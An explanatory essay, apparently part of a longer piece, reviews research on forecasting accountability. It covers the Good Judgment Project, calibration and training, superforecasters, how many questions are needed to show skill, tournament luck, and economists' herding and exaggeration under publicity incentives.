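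About 15% of the outcome group dropped out, compared with about 20% of the process group. If the less committed forecasters left the process group, those who remained should have been better than average, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. But the people who left may have been those who cared most about accuracy and were annoyed that nobody was scoring it, in which case part of the gap would be a selection effect.

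The researchers also tested only one version of process accountability, and they acknowledge that a different version might have worked better. The process group received feedback less often than the outcome group. For the first three months, that feedback included examples of good reasoning but no ratings of the forecasters' own reasoning.

### Rewarding good habits

In all three groups, people who reported using more of the training's guidelines, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before, made better forecasts. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to follow the guidelines, was the least accurate. The guidelines probably help less when people use them to earn points than when they use them to get the answer right. Some of the correlation between guideline use and accuracy may also arise because conscientious people both follow guidelines and forecast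 well.

Professional analysts are judged mostly on their process. Tetlock and Mellers reproduce a list of eight standards for analysts from a 2007 directive of the US intelligence community. Seven cover how analysts reason and present their work. The eighth is accuracy, with the caveat that it is sometimes hard to establish. Defenders of judging analysts on process argue that it is unfair to blame them for events outside their control, and that some forecasts change what happens. For example, if a government acts on a warning and prevents a war, the analyst who gave the warning looks wrong.

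The process group did explain their forecasts better. Forecasters elsewhere in the tournament read the groups' comments without knowing who had written them. They changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the comments they saw from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group the comment came from. Readers also rated the process group's comments as more useful, mostly because they were longer and used more ideas from the training.

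So scoring people only on results has a drawback in organisations whose members need to learn from each other. The hybrid system avoided most of this drawback while keeping individual accuracy about as high. A ledger could copy it by asking for a short written reason with each forecast and having forecasters rate each other's reasons.

### Scored and unscored forecasters

None of this shows that scoring is better than not scoring, because everyone on the main site received some kind of score. The evidence on that question comes from the separate website, where the unscored group's averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.41 and the scored group's had 0.28. That is a large gap, but scoring alone may not have caused it.

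The researchers describe this comparison inconsistently. In their methods, they say they randomly assigned people who joined the separate site to be scored or not. In their results, they warn that the groups were not well matched and that they hadn't assigned people to the control condition at random. The warning clearly applies to any comparison between the control group and the main experiment, because the researchers recruited people for the separate site through press coverage of earlier seasons, asked less of them when they joined, and didn't randomly assign people to one site or the other. But the warning comes right after the comparison of 0.41 with 0.28, and their table puts both scores on the separate site. Most likely, they did randomise within the separate site and worded the warning too broadly.

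Even so, the scored group on the separate site also had regular feedback and about 15 minutes of training, while the unscored group had neither. To check whether training explained the gap, the researchers looked at the main site, where untrained people in an outcome condition did as well as trained ones (0.27 and 0.28). They concluded that accountability made the difference. But the check involved different people and a longer course, and training of less than an hour had improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in the project's own trials over four seasons. An 11% improvement would have lowered the unscored group's 0.41 by about 0.045, roughly a third of the gap. So training may explain some of the difference but probably not most of it.

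The rest of the gap between the scored and unscored groups could have several causes. Scores may have taught people to forecast better, or the prospect of a score may have made them take more care. Scores may also have given people a reason to keep coming back. The tournament scored each forecast for every day it stood, so anyone who lost interest and left an old forecast in place would do badly even if it had been sensible at first. The researchers published dropout figures for the main site but not for the separate one. To the extent that boredom explains the gap, scoring made the group's forecasts more useful without making anyone a better judge of world politics.

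The researchers also estimated that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability, with both measured against no accountability. That estimate combines results from the two websites, so it isn't a randomised result. The process group might have beaten an unscored group of similar people by more or less than the estimate implies.

This experiment is also weak evidence about public ledgers in particular, because it tested feedback combined with accountability to the organisers. Participants saw their scores and rankings inside the tournament's website, and the researchers didn't vary whether outsiders could see them.

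### Where scoring is likely to help

The psychologist who led the experiment doesn't think accountability helps everywhere. In a doctoral dissertation supervised by Tetlock, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), Welton Chang reports a series of studies on tasks in which luck or political loyalties play a large part. Holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance on these tasks and sometimes made it worse, though certain kinds of accountability helped in some settings.

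The tournament was probably one of the favourable settings, even though luck plays a large part in world politics. It had more than 130 questions with clear answers, which arrived steadily over ten months. Few public ledgers come close. The State of AI Report's team makes about ten predictions a year, so it would need nearly 14 years to see as many outcomes. Rodney Brooks has waited years to learn whether many of his predictions were right.

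Forecasters need many outcomes to judge their calibration. Suppose that events a forecaster calls 90% likely happen only 80% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, she can expect four misses instead of two. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have four or more misses about 13% of the time, so she could reasonably attribute hers to bad luck. After 100 forecasts, she can expect 20 misses instead of 10. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have at least that many only about once in 500 times, so bad luck would no longer be a reasonable explanation.

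### What kind of feedback works

A ledger can show a forecaster whether each event happened, her average score, or how often events happened at each level of confidence. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared several kinds of feedback in an experiment with four sessions of 55 forecasts each. People received feedback before each of the last three sessions. Those who got feedback on their calibration became better calibrated and less prone to give probabilities that were too high.

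Feedback can also help people who forecast a range instead of a probability. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, participants looked at a series of numbers and gave a range that they thought had a certain probability of containing the true value. They were overconfident at first, but improved significantly on new series after feedback.

More feedback doesn't always make forecasts more accurate, though. In experiments from 2022, people who saw the outcome after every judgment became less likely to forecast too high, but their forecasts became more erratic. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall error hardly changed. People may have overreacted to the latest result. If so, showing forecasters a calibration table every few months would work better than alerting them to every hit and miss.

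Weather forecasters have about the best conditions for learning from feedback. They make similar forecasts every day and find out the next day whether it rained. An experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands by the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Harald Daan, and a related field study, found that feedback on calibration was effective. But forecasters gain experience while they receive feedback, as the title of Murphy (1985), *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, suggests. Comparing the first year with the second, as Murphy and Daan did, can't fully separate the two. Weather forecasters' success also may not carry over to people who forecast a different kind of event every week.

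### Calibration over three years

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project got regular scores on more varied questions. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions in the project's first three seasons, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. For each forecast, they checked whether the outcome the person thought most likely happened. On average, people were 65.4% confident in that outcome and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about two percentage points.

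This calibration is remarkably good. The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study had been persistently overconfident, and Moore and colleagues point out that they had lacked training, practice, rewards for accuracy and prompt feedback. The tournament's forecasters received regular Brier scores and appeared by username on a leaderboard. Those who stayed for the year and made at least 25 forecasts were paid $150 or $250, regardless of accuracy. But they were different people from Tetlock's experts and answered different questions, and the analysis included no unscored forecasters, so it can't establish that scoring caused the good calibration.

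If people learn calibration from scores, they should improve as they receive more of them. Moore and colleagues found that calibration improved between the start and end of a tournament year, but forecasters with two or three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. This is some evidence against the idea that a long record keeps making people better, especially since the people who came back each year were presumably the keenest. But the average error was only two points, which left little room for improvement. Perhaps people learn most of what they can from scores within a few months.

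Confidence rose from 59.0% in the first month of the first season to 76.4% in the last month of the third, and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 76.1%. These increases may not reflect learning, because the questions changed too, and both figures tend to rise as a question's closing date approaches and the answer becomes more obvious. The same effect makes the forecasters look better when Moore and colleagues compare them with meteorologists. The tournament forecasters' Brier scores were close to those for next-day rain forecasts only in the last week before each question closed.

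Regular scoring also didn't stop forecasters from being overconfident. In 7.8% of the forecasts, people said they were certain, but they were right only 84% of the time. When they said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. Many of the worst errors came from people who claimed certainty soon after a question opened. By Aldous's formula, saying 100% when the true chance is 84% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.026 on the 0-to-1 scale, a penalty forecasters could easily overlook.

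### An hour of training

The strongest evidence on calibration in these data comes from an experiment on training. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive either an hour of online training before their first forecast or none. The course covered base rates, averaging different opinions and the dangers of overconfidence. It also had a quiz in which people said how sure they were of each answer and then learned how accurate they had been, much like a small private ledger.

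Training cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people who worked alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among people in teams. The benefit lasted throughout the year. Most of it came from people becoming less confident, since training raised the share of correct forecasts by less than one percentage point in both groups.

The untrained people received scores all year and still ended up more overconfident than people who had also taken a one-hour course. Anyone starting a ledger should therefore probably offer forecasters some training first, because it takes little time and works before the first question closes. Mellers and colleagues used the same tournament for randomised tests of training, teamwork and tracking (grouping the best forecasters together). Like Moore and colleagues, they mainly asked what else helps people who already take part in a scored tournament.

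### Do tournaments moderate political views?

Tetlock and colleagues suspected that people in polarised debates would make more careful claims if they joined a forecasting tournament. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes later looked for a related effect on political attitudes. Their abstract, reprinted by the blog Marginal Revolution (2018) in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, gives the example of someone who says that Donald Trump will start a ruinous trade war, or that he will save America's factory workers. In a tournament, that person has to turn the claim into probabilities and see how accurate they are over many questions. In theory, this should make people more willing to change their minds.

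Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes ran a two-year forecasting tournament on events in American politics, and the results fit the theory. Active forecasters had less polarised policy preferences than non-forecasters, described their own politics as more moderate, and attributed more moderate views to the other side. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, took the research to suggest that regular forecasting may improve a person's character.

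That claim is stronger than a comparison between active forecasters and non-forecasters can support. People choose whether to keep forecasting, and someone with moderate views may enjoy putting a 60% chance on a policy's success more than someone who is sure it will be a disaster. More moderate views also aren't necessarily more accurate, since the facts sometimes favour one side. A better test would recruit committed partisans, randomly assign some of them to forecast, and measure everyone's views before and after, including those of people who drop out.

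## How much of the gain comes from finding better forecasters

Selection can improve a tournament's published forecasts even if no forecaster gets better. The organisers can keep only the people with the best past scores, or keep everyone and give those people more weight. Weighting often works better because it keeps some of the benefit of averaging many people's forecasts.

Suppose two forecasters make unrelated errors, and one is typically 10 percentage points off and the other 20. A simple average of their forecasts is typically about 11 points off, slightly worse than the better forecaster alone. If the organisers give the better forecaster four times as much weight, the combined forecast is typically about 9 points off. But if they misjudge skill from a short record and give the weaker forecaster four times as much weight instead, the combined forecast is typically about 16 points off.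 So selection helps only if past scores identify skill fairly reliably.

### The superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence on how much of the gain comes from finding better forecasters. In the first year of the tournament, which ended in April 2012, it scored its volunteers on 85 questions. It then picked 60 of them, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12 for the second year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains that the project took five people from each of its 12 experimental groups. This kept volunteers from winning a place just because the researchers had given them training or teammates.

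The superforecasters did much better than everyone else in the second year. The scores below are on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
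| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, superforecasters scored 0.20 better than untrained people working alone. Training accounts for about 0.03 of that and ordinary teamwork for about 0.08. The remaining 0.09 is the difference between an ordinary team and a superforecaster team. In the first week, that difference was 0.15 out of a total of 0.21. This division is rough, partly because people chose which questions to answer.

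The last step also includes more than selection. Superforecasters had talented teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. The project put all 60 of its top performers in elite teams. To isolate the effect of selection, it would have had to leave some of them, chosen at random, working as before.

Later work by Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, suggests that teamwork had an effect of its own. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares people who just made a cut-off with people who just missed it. The two groups should be about equally skilled, so a gap between them points to what happened after the cut. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, concludes that superforecasters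 are "partly discovered and partly created".

### Where the rest of the gain came from

In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) credit the project's success to five things: finding talented forecasters, training people, putting them in teams, putting the best in elite teams, and combining the forecasts with an algorithm. The project's researchers have never said exactly how much each one contributed.

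The algorithm gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people who had been accurate or had put in more effort. It usually also pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, because people who agree often have different evidence for the same conclusion. For example, a combined forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and squaring those odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. The project used its data to estimate how far to push. The result was up to 60% more accurate than a simple average of a control group's forecasts. That figure is for several methods combined, so we can't tell from it how much the weighting by track record contributed.

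*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) collects other figures from Tetlock's book and talks. Ordinary teams were about 10% more accurate than the crowd's combined forecast. Prediction markets did about 20% better than those teams, and superforecaster teams did 15% to 30% better than the markets. These figures imply that superforecaster teams had Brier scores 32% to 44% lower than those of ordinary teams. Training improved scores by only about a tenth. Finding good forecasters and putting them together was therefore probably the project's most effective change to the people making the forecasts, although nobody knows how much of the gain came from finding them and how much from putting them together.

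### Does skill last?

Top scorers usually have some luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next set of questions, so their later scores tend to fall back towards the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the first-year rankings had been pure luck, the 60 superforecasters would have scored about average in the second year.

Mellers and colleagues saw no sign of regression to the mean in that year. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected from luck alone. But the superforecasters also had help from elite teams, which could have hidden some regression.

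Correlations across a wider group are more informative. A correlation of 1 would mean that last year's results predicted this year's perfectly, and 0 that they were useless for prediction. Kokotajlo gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 for all forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports lower correlations for leaderboard ranks, 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. For traders in the project's prediction markets, ranked by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. These sources used different measures, so the difference doesn't mean that either is wrong.

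The correlation between one year's scores and the next also indicates how much of a lead to expect the next year. A forecaster who finished two standard deviations better than average, usually in the top 2% or 3%, should expect a lead of about 1.3 standard deviations the next year if the correlation is 0.65, and 0.8 if it is 0.4. She would probably still be well above average, but no longer exceptional.

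### How long a record has to be

We can compare two people who answered the same questions by averaging the differences between their Brier scores on each question. Luck makes the individual differences vary widely. For two people who are typically 10 and 17 percentage points off on uncertain questions, realistic values are a true advantage of 0.02 for the better forecaster and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the differences, both on the 0-to-1 scale.

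The average difference over N questions has a standard deviation of 0.2/√N. By the usual statistical standard, a gap is convincing if it is at least 1.96 times that figure, because luck alone would produce so large a gap in one direction or the other only 5% of the time. The number of questions needed is therefore:

(1.96 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 384

Even with 384 questions, the measured gap would fall short of the standard about half the time, because luck can also work against the better forecaster. The two forecasters would need about 784 questions for an 80% chance of meeting it. Halving the gap, say from 0.02 to 0.01, quadruples the number of questions needed.

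The number of questions needed rises further when the questions are related. Five questions about the same war may all depend on one ceasefire, so a forecaster who guesses right about the ceasefire gets credit five times. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.25, the two forecasters need 768 questions instead of 384. A ledger that adds ten forecasts a year, or covers only the abilities of major new AI models, is unlikely to reach that number.

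Choosing between the two forecasters doesn't require that much certainty. In the same example, the better one would be ahead about 67% of the time after 20 questions and 84% of the time after 100. It makes sense to follow whoever has the better record in the meantime, as long as nobody treats that lead as proof of greater skill.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, applies similar reasoning to a contest in which members of the University of York's mathematics department forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002, but estimates that the margin must be about 0.02 before it is almost certain that the winner is the best forecaster, and concludes that the victory was probably luck. The runner-up had just copied bookmakers' odds. MacKay could confidently rank the leading players only to within three to five places.

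### Why the winner may not be the best

Luck matters even more when many people compete. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The best contestant knew the true probabilities, the worst was typically off by 30 percentage points, and the rest were spread evenly between them. The winner was most often someone ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

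This happens because the best forecasters make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score. If every event has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 25 points over 100 questions, where fewer is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26 points, but her total typically varies by about 1 point either way, so she has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With hundreds of such people in the contest, a few will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions, and Aldous would expect the winner to score about 23.

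The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave the best contestant an error of 10 or 15 points, more accurate contestants became more likely to win, although the winner was still often not among the most accurate. The simulation also assumes that contestants' errors are unrelated. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, as Aldous acknowledges, so fewer of them would probably stray far enough from the others to win by luck.

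The Good Judgment Project was partly protected from this problem because it chose 60 people instead of one winner and then tested them on new questions. A sponsor who gives a prize or a job to the top scorer has neither safeguard.

### Spotting talent early

Organisers can't always wait for hundreds of results, so researchers have looked for quicker signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein tested many of these signs on 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and checked how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. They also checked how well test scores and background details, which don't depend on the split, predicted accuracy.

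| Sign of skill | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness of all forecasts to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| Closeness of first forecasts to the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
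| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was the best guide to who would forecast well. The second best was closeness to the crowd's average forecast, which can be measured as soon as several people have answered. Closeness works because the average is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. But someone who is right when everyone else is wrong looks like a bad forecaster until the results come in. Rewarding closeness also gives people a reason to copy the crowd.

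Forecasters' behavior was generally a better guide to their accuracy than what they said about themselves. The most accurate forecasters tended to start near the consensus, give fairly confident probabilities, and then make frequent small changes. These are only correlations, so a weak forecaster who starts making small changes every day won't necessarily improve.

Combining several signs of a good forecaster works better than using one. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 participants over the project's first two years. According to Kokotajlo, its model, which used people's abilities, thinking styles, working conditions and effort, had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. He gives about the same correlation between forecasters' scores from one year to the next. However, organisers can't measure effort until people have started forecasting.

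A newer approach is to give people an exam. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, presents a one-hour test that includes real forecasting questions and covers skills such as using base rates and updating on evidence. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes the test's format, in which people give five increasing values for an unknown quantity to show how likely they think different outcomes are.

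Himmelstein and colleagues report that the test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87, which is higher than the 0.74 correlation between two halves of a forecaster's record. The 75% figure may therefore describe underlying skill after a correction for luck, or accuracy over a larger set of questions. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as known superforecasters. But a third of superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile, so an organiser who hired only from the top quarter would reject them.

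### Reading one person's record

The correlation could reach 0.74 with halves that averaged only about 21 questions each because a large group of volunteers includes people who are careless or badly overconfident, and a few dozen questions are often enough to tell them from the good forecasters. Separating two forecasters of similar ability can take 384 questions. The correlation may also make skill look more stable than it is, because random halves can contain questions about the same events.

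A short record is most useful for exposing serious overconfidence. If someone gives ten unrelated events a 95% chance each and three don't happen, she is probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would miss three or more only about 1% of the time. But if all ten happen, readers learn little, because someone whose real hit rate was 85% would also get all ten right about one time in five.

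How a reader found the forecaster also matters. If he picked her before seeing any scores, her record is a fair sample of her ability, though perhaps a small one. If he heard of her because she came top out of thousands, her winning score almost certainly overstates her ability, and her later forecasts are a better guide.

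## How reputation and rankings distort forecasts

A forecaster who ranks first among thousands may gain clients, newspaper profiles or a better job, even if she was mostly lucky. These rewards give her reasons to care about more than her average score. Economists have worked out how such rewards could lead forecasters to publish forecasts that differ from what they believe, and have tested the theory mainly on other economists' forecasts.

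A forecaster may herd to seem well informed, publishing a number closer to the consensus than her own information warrants, or exaggerate to win a contest, publishing a number further from it than her information warrants.

### Wanting to seem well informed

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models both motives. Forecasters start with the same public estimate of, say, next year's economic growth. Each then receives a private signal, the true figure plus a random error. The signal doesn't have to be secret information, since forecasters who feed the same public data into different models will also reach different figures.

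An honest forecaster averages the public estimate and her own signal, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If the public estimate is 2%, her signal is 4%, and the two are equally precise, her honest forecast is 3%.

If her pay depends only on how close her forecast comes to the truth, she should say 3%, as she would under a proper scoring rule. A problem arises when her audience wants to know how good her private information is. The audience already knew the 2%, so it gives her no credit for that. It tries to work out her signal from her forecast, then compares the signal with what happened.

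If a forecaster predicts growth of 3%, an audience that takes her at face value will infer that her signal was 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects that signal to look a percentage point too high. She would seem better informed if the audience thought her signal had been 3%. An honest forecaster with a signal of 3% would predict 2.5%, so she predicts that instead of 3%.

### When the audience catches on

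An experienced audience would notice that forecasters shade their numbers towards the public estimate, and would correct for it. If a forecaster with a 4% signal reported 2.5%, the audience would infer the 4%, and she would gain nothing by shading. She would then want to report 2.25%, and the audience would learn to correct for that too. No rule for turning signals into exact numbers can last, because a forecaster gains by departing from whatever rule the audience expects.

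Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster can still credibly report whether her signal was above or below 2%, but not by how much. These reports no longer lean towards the public estimate, but they contain less information. In the example, an honest forecast would halve the expected squared error of the public estimate. Knowing only the direction of her signal cuts it by about 32%, so readers lose more than a third of the possible improvement.

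A forecaster's incentive to shade her forecasts therefore depends heavily on how readers judge her. If readers of a ledger look only at the gap between her forecasts and the outcomes, she has no reason to shade them. An employer who tries to work out how much she knew that others didn't may give her a reason, even though that seems a more intelligent way to judge her. The incentive also depends on a public estimate existing, so it should be weakest on questions where nobody has a settled view.

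A different kind of herding can occur when forecasters publish one after another. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which good forecasters tend to receive similar signals. A forecaster who disagrees with the previous one then risks looking like a bad one, so she ignores her own information and copies him. Her forecast adds no new information, although readers may take it as confirmation. A ledger can largely prevent this by collecting everyone's first forecast before showing anyone else's.

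### Wanting to win

In a contest where only the closest forecast wins, the same forecaster with the same signal has a reason to forecast more than 3%. Her honest forecast is the most likely to be exactly right, but if a higher one won, she would share the prize with fewer rivals, because most of them will forecast closer to the public estimate of 2%.

If she moves slightly above 3%, her chance of being right hardly changes, because the probability curve is flat near its peak, but the number of rivals she would share the prize with starts to fall immediately. She keeps moving until the lost chance of winning outweighs the larger share of the prize.

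Her rivals reason the same way, so her best forecast depends on theirs. For a contest with very many entrants and equally precise information, the weight *a* that each forecaster puts on her signal satisfies *a*² + *a* = 1, so *a* is about 0.618. She therefore forecasts 2% plus 0.618 times the two-point gap, or about 3.24%.

| What she wants | Weight on her signal | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To report what she believes | 0.50 | 3.00% |
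| To seem well informed to an audience that takes her at face value | 0.25 | 2.50% |
| To win a contest with many entrants | 0.62 | 3.24% |

In theory, this exaggeration does less damage than herding, because a reader who knew that every entrant put a weight of 0.618 on her signal could calculate the honest forecast of 3% from the exaggerated 3.24%. But readers rarely know the weight, and anyone who takes the exaggerated forecast at face value will be misled.

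Most professional forecasters presumably care about both reputation and winning. In 2013 Marinovic and colleagues combined the two motives in one model and found that the resulting distortions cancel out only at one exact balance. If the public estimate and each forecaster's own signal have a typical error of one percentage point, forecasters are honest when reputation has 20% of the weight and the contest 80%. With more weight on reputation they herd, and at 50% or more they stop revealing their exact signals.

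### What publicity does to economists

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum describe how much publicity a winning economist can get. *Business Week* used to print a profile and photograph of the previous year's most accurate forecaster. The *Wall Street Journal* gave its winner a separate article, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner. When Lawrence Meyer was nominated to the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's top forecast. Reporters had little reason to embarrass the worst forecasters, because the surveys relied on unpaid economists.

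Laster and colleagues show that publicity can create disagreement even among forecasters who hold the same beliefs. Suppose 50 economists all think growth has a 20% chance of being 3% and a 4% chance of being zero, and they care only about publicity, which is split among those who forecast correctly. If everyone forecast 3%, each would have a 20% chance of getting a fiftieth of the publicity, while someone who switched to zero would have a 4% chance of getting all of it. Economists would keep switching until, of the 50, ten forecast 3% and two forecast zero. Each of those twelve could then expect 2% of the publicity on average.

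In this example, the two economists who forecast zero growth don't expect it. A newspaper reader would see a lively debate about the economy, and if growth turned out to be zero, those two would seem to have foreseen it.

Real economists also care about accuracy, but how much depends on their employer. Laster and colleagues sorted 20 years of growth forecasts in *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* by the forecaster's industry. Economists at banks and industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who gain the most from publicity, strayed furthest. The consensus was more accurate than almost any individual forecaster, so anyone who wanted only accuracy could have copied it.

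This pattern fits the publicity theory, but people's choice of where to work could also explain it. Someone who starts a forecasting firm may be unusually sure of her own judgment, and so make bold forecasts that she sincerely believes.

### Measuring exaggeration

Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that even honest forecasts of economic growth vary less from year to year than growth itself does. Nobody can foresee everything that will affect the economy, so a sensible forecaster stays fairly close to the average. Commentators sometimes cite this smaller variation as evidence that economists herd, but a better test is whether forecast errors are related to the forecasts. If forecasters exaggerate, their high forecasts will tend to be too high and their low ones too low, whereas herding should produce the opposite pattern.

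Marinovic and colleagues used this idea to estimate their model from 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters put a weight of about 0.27 on their private signals, when an honest forecaster would have used about 0.13. If the public estimate was 3% and a forecaster's signal was 5%, the honest forecast was about 3.3%, but she said about 3.5%. The honest weight is small because the signals were poor, with an error variance about 6.5 times the variance of growth itself.

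Reputation had an estimated weight of about 0.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken literally, this estimate implies that the economists made their forecasts as if they were competing in a contest.

A forecaster who overrates her own information would also give it too much weight, though, even when honestly reporting her beliefs. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with such overconfidence. They also assume that all forecasters start from the same public estimate, and they suspect that dropping this assumption would reduce the apparent exaggeration. Their results are therefore good evidence that forecasters gave too much weight to their own information, but much weaker evidence that they were dishonest.

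### Do established forecasters become bolder?

A forecaster's incentives may change over a career. A beginner might make wild forecasts to get noticed, or might stay with the crowd until she is secure. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists in the *Business Week* survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established.

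According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), Lamont studied 118 economists and 15 economic models from 1971 to 1992. With every ten years of experience, forecasters strayed a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus on growth, a sizeable amount when growth is often only 2% or 3%.

Age was probably not the main cause, because forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, while the 11 who founded firms named after themselves became much bolder. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told the magazine that "when you own your own firm, you just want publicity more".

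Researchers did not find the same effect of age in other surveys. In *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark repeated the test in 1997 on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark thought a difference in how the surveys worked could explain both results. One obvious difference is that the Philadelphia survey identifies forecasters only by a code number, so they get no publicity from it.

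But anonymity can't be the whole explanation, because Lamont's result also failed to hold in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, which printed names. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) examined that survey's panel from 1982 to 2002. After ten years on the panel, economists were about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average interest-rate forecast than newcomers were, so if anything they had become slightly more cautious.

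The effect of owning a firm held up much better. Economists whose firms bore their names made interest rate forecasts that were 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the average than other economists' forecasts. Mitchell and Pearce also report that the fall in accuracy Lamont found disappears once they account for self-employment. Together, these studies suggest that forecasters become bolder when they have something to sell, and that experience alone has little effect.

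The *Wall Street Journal* panel is also a test of how publishing forecasts under economists' names affects accuracy. The newspaper printed each economist's name and employer beside the forecast, and in later years discussed how accurate the previous set had been. Of the 33 economists who made at least 20 forecasts, only eight predicted short-term interest rates better than a simple assumption of no change. None beat the same assumption for long-term rates or the dollar–yen exchange rate.

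Markets are hard to predict, so these economists were unlikely to do much better than the no-change forecast. They could have matched it by copying the latest figures, which the newspaper usually printed alongside their forecasts, but most did not, even over twenty years of forecasting publicly under their own names.

### Bold forecasts can also be informed

Marinovic and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows her information is unusually good has an honest reason to stray from the consensus, so an unusual forecast isn't necessarily a publicity stunt. Other forecasters may then stray too, to look equally well informed. Boldness might also rise with experience because older forecasters have had longer to learn how good they are.

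Marinovic and colleagues review research showing that stock analysts' bold forecasts have been more accurate than those that stay with the herd, and that analysts tend to herd less as they gain experience. But among the economists Lamont studied, radical forecasts were less accurate. Perhaps an analyst who follows a few companies closely can learn things that others don't know, while most economists have access to the same government statistics.

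Bold forecasts about the economy may still contain useful information. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2021), in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, found that when the spread of forecasts had a longer tail on one side, this skew helped predict how official figures would differ from expectations. They think this may be because people with better information made bold forecasts. If so, an editor who throws out unusual forecasts may be discarding the most valuable ones.

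### Does anonymity make forecasters honest?

If publicity distorts forecasts, hiding forecasters' names should help. The Philadelphia survey identifies forecasters by code number partly for this reason. In a 1993 description of the survey, the economist Dean Croushore wrote that anonymity lets people give their real views without fear of embarrassment or pressure to conform. But he also noted that anonymous forecasters can't claim credit for good forecasts, and that some economists thought the lack of accountability might make forecasters careless.

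Marinovic and colleagues found that anonymous forecasts were more spread out than forecasts in a named survey. If named forecasters exaggerate to get attention, the anonymous forecasts should have been closer together. The wider spread could mean that anonymous forecasters were more honest if named forecasters were herding, but the *Business Week* estimate points to exaggeration.

The most likely explanation is that many forecasters don't write a separate forecast for the anonymous survey, so their answers still reflect the effects of publicity. People in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often submit the numbers they have already prepared for publication, because changing them is a nuisance and the survey's editor might notice the difference. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) also reports direct evidence that forecasters do this.

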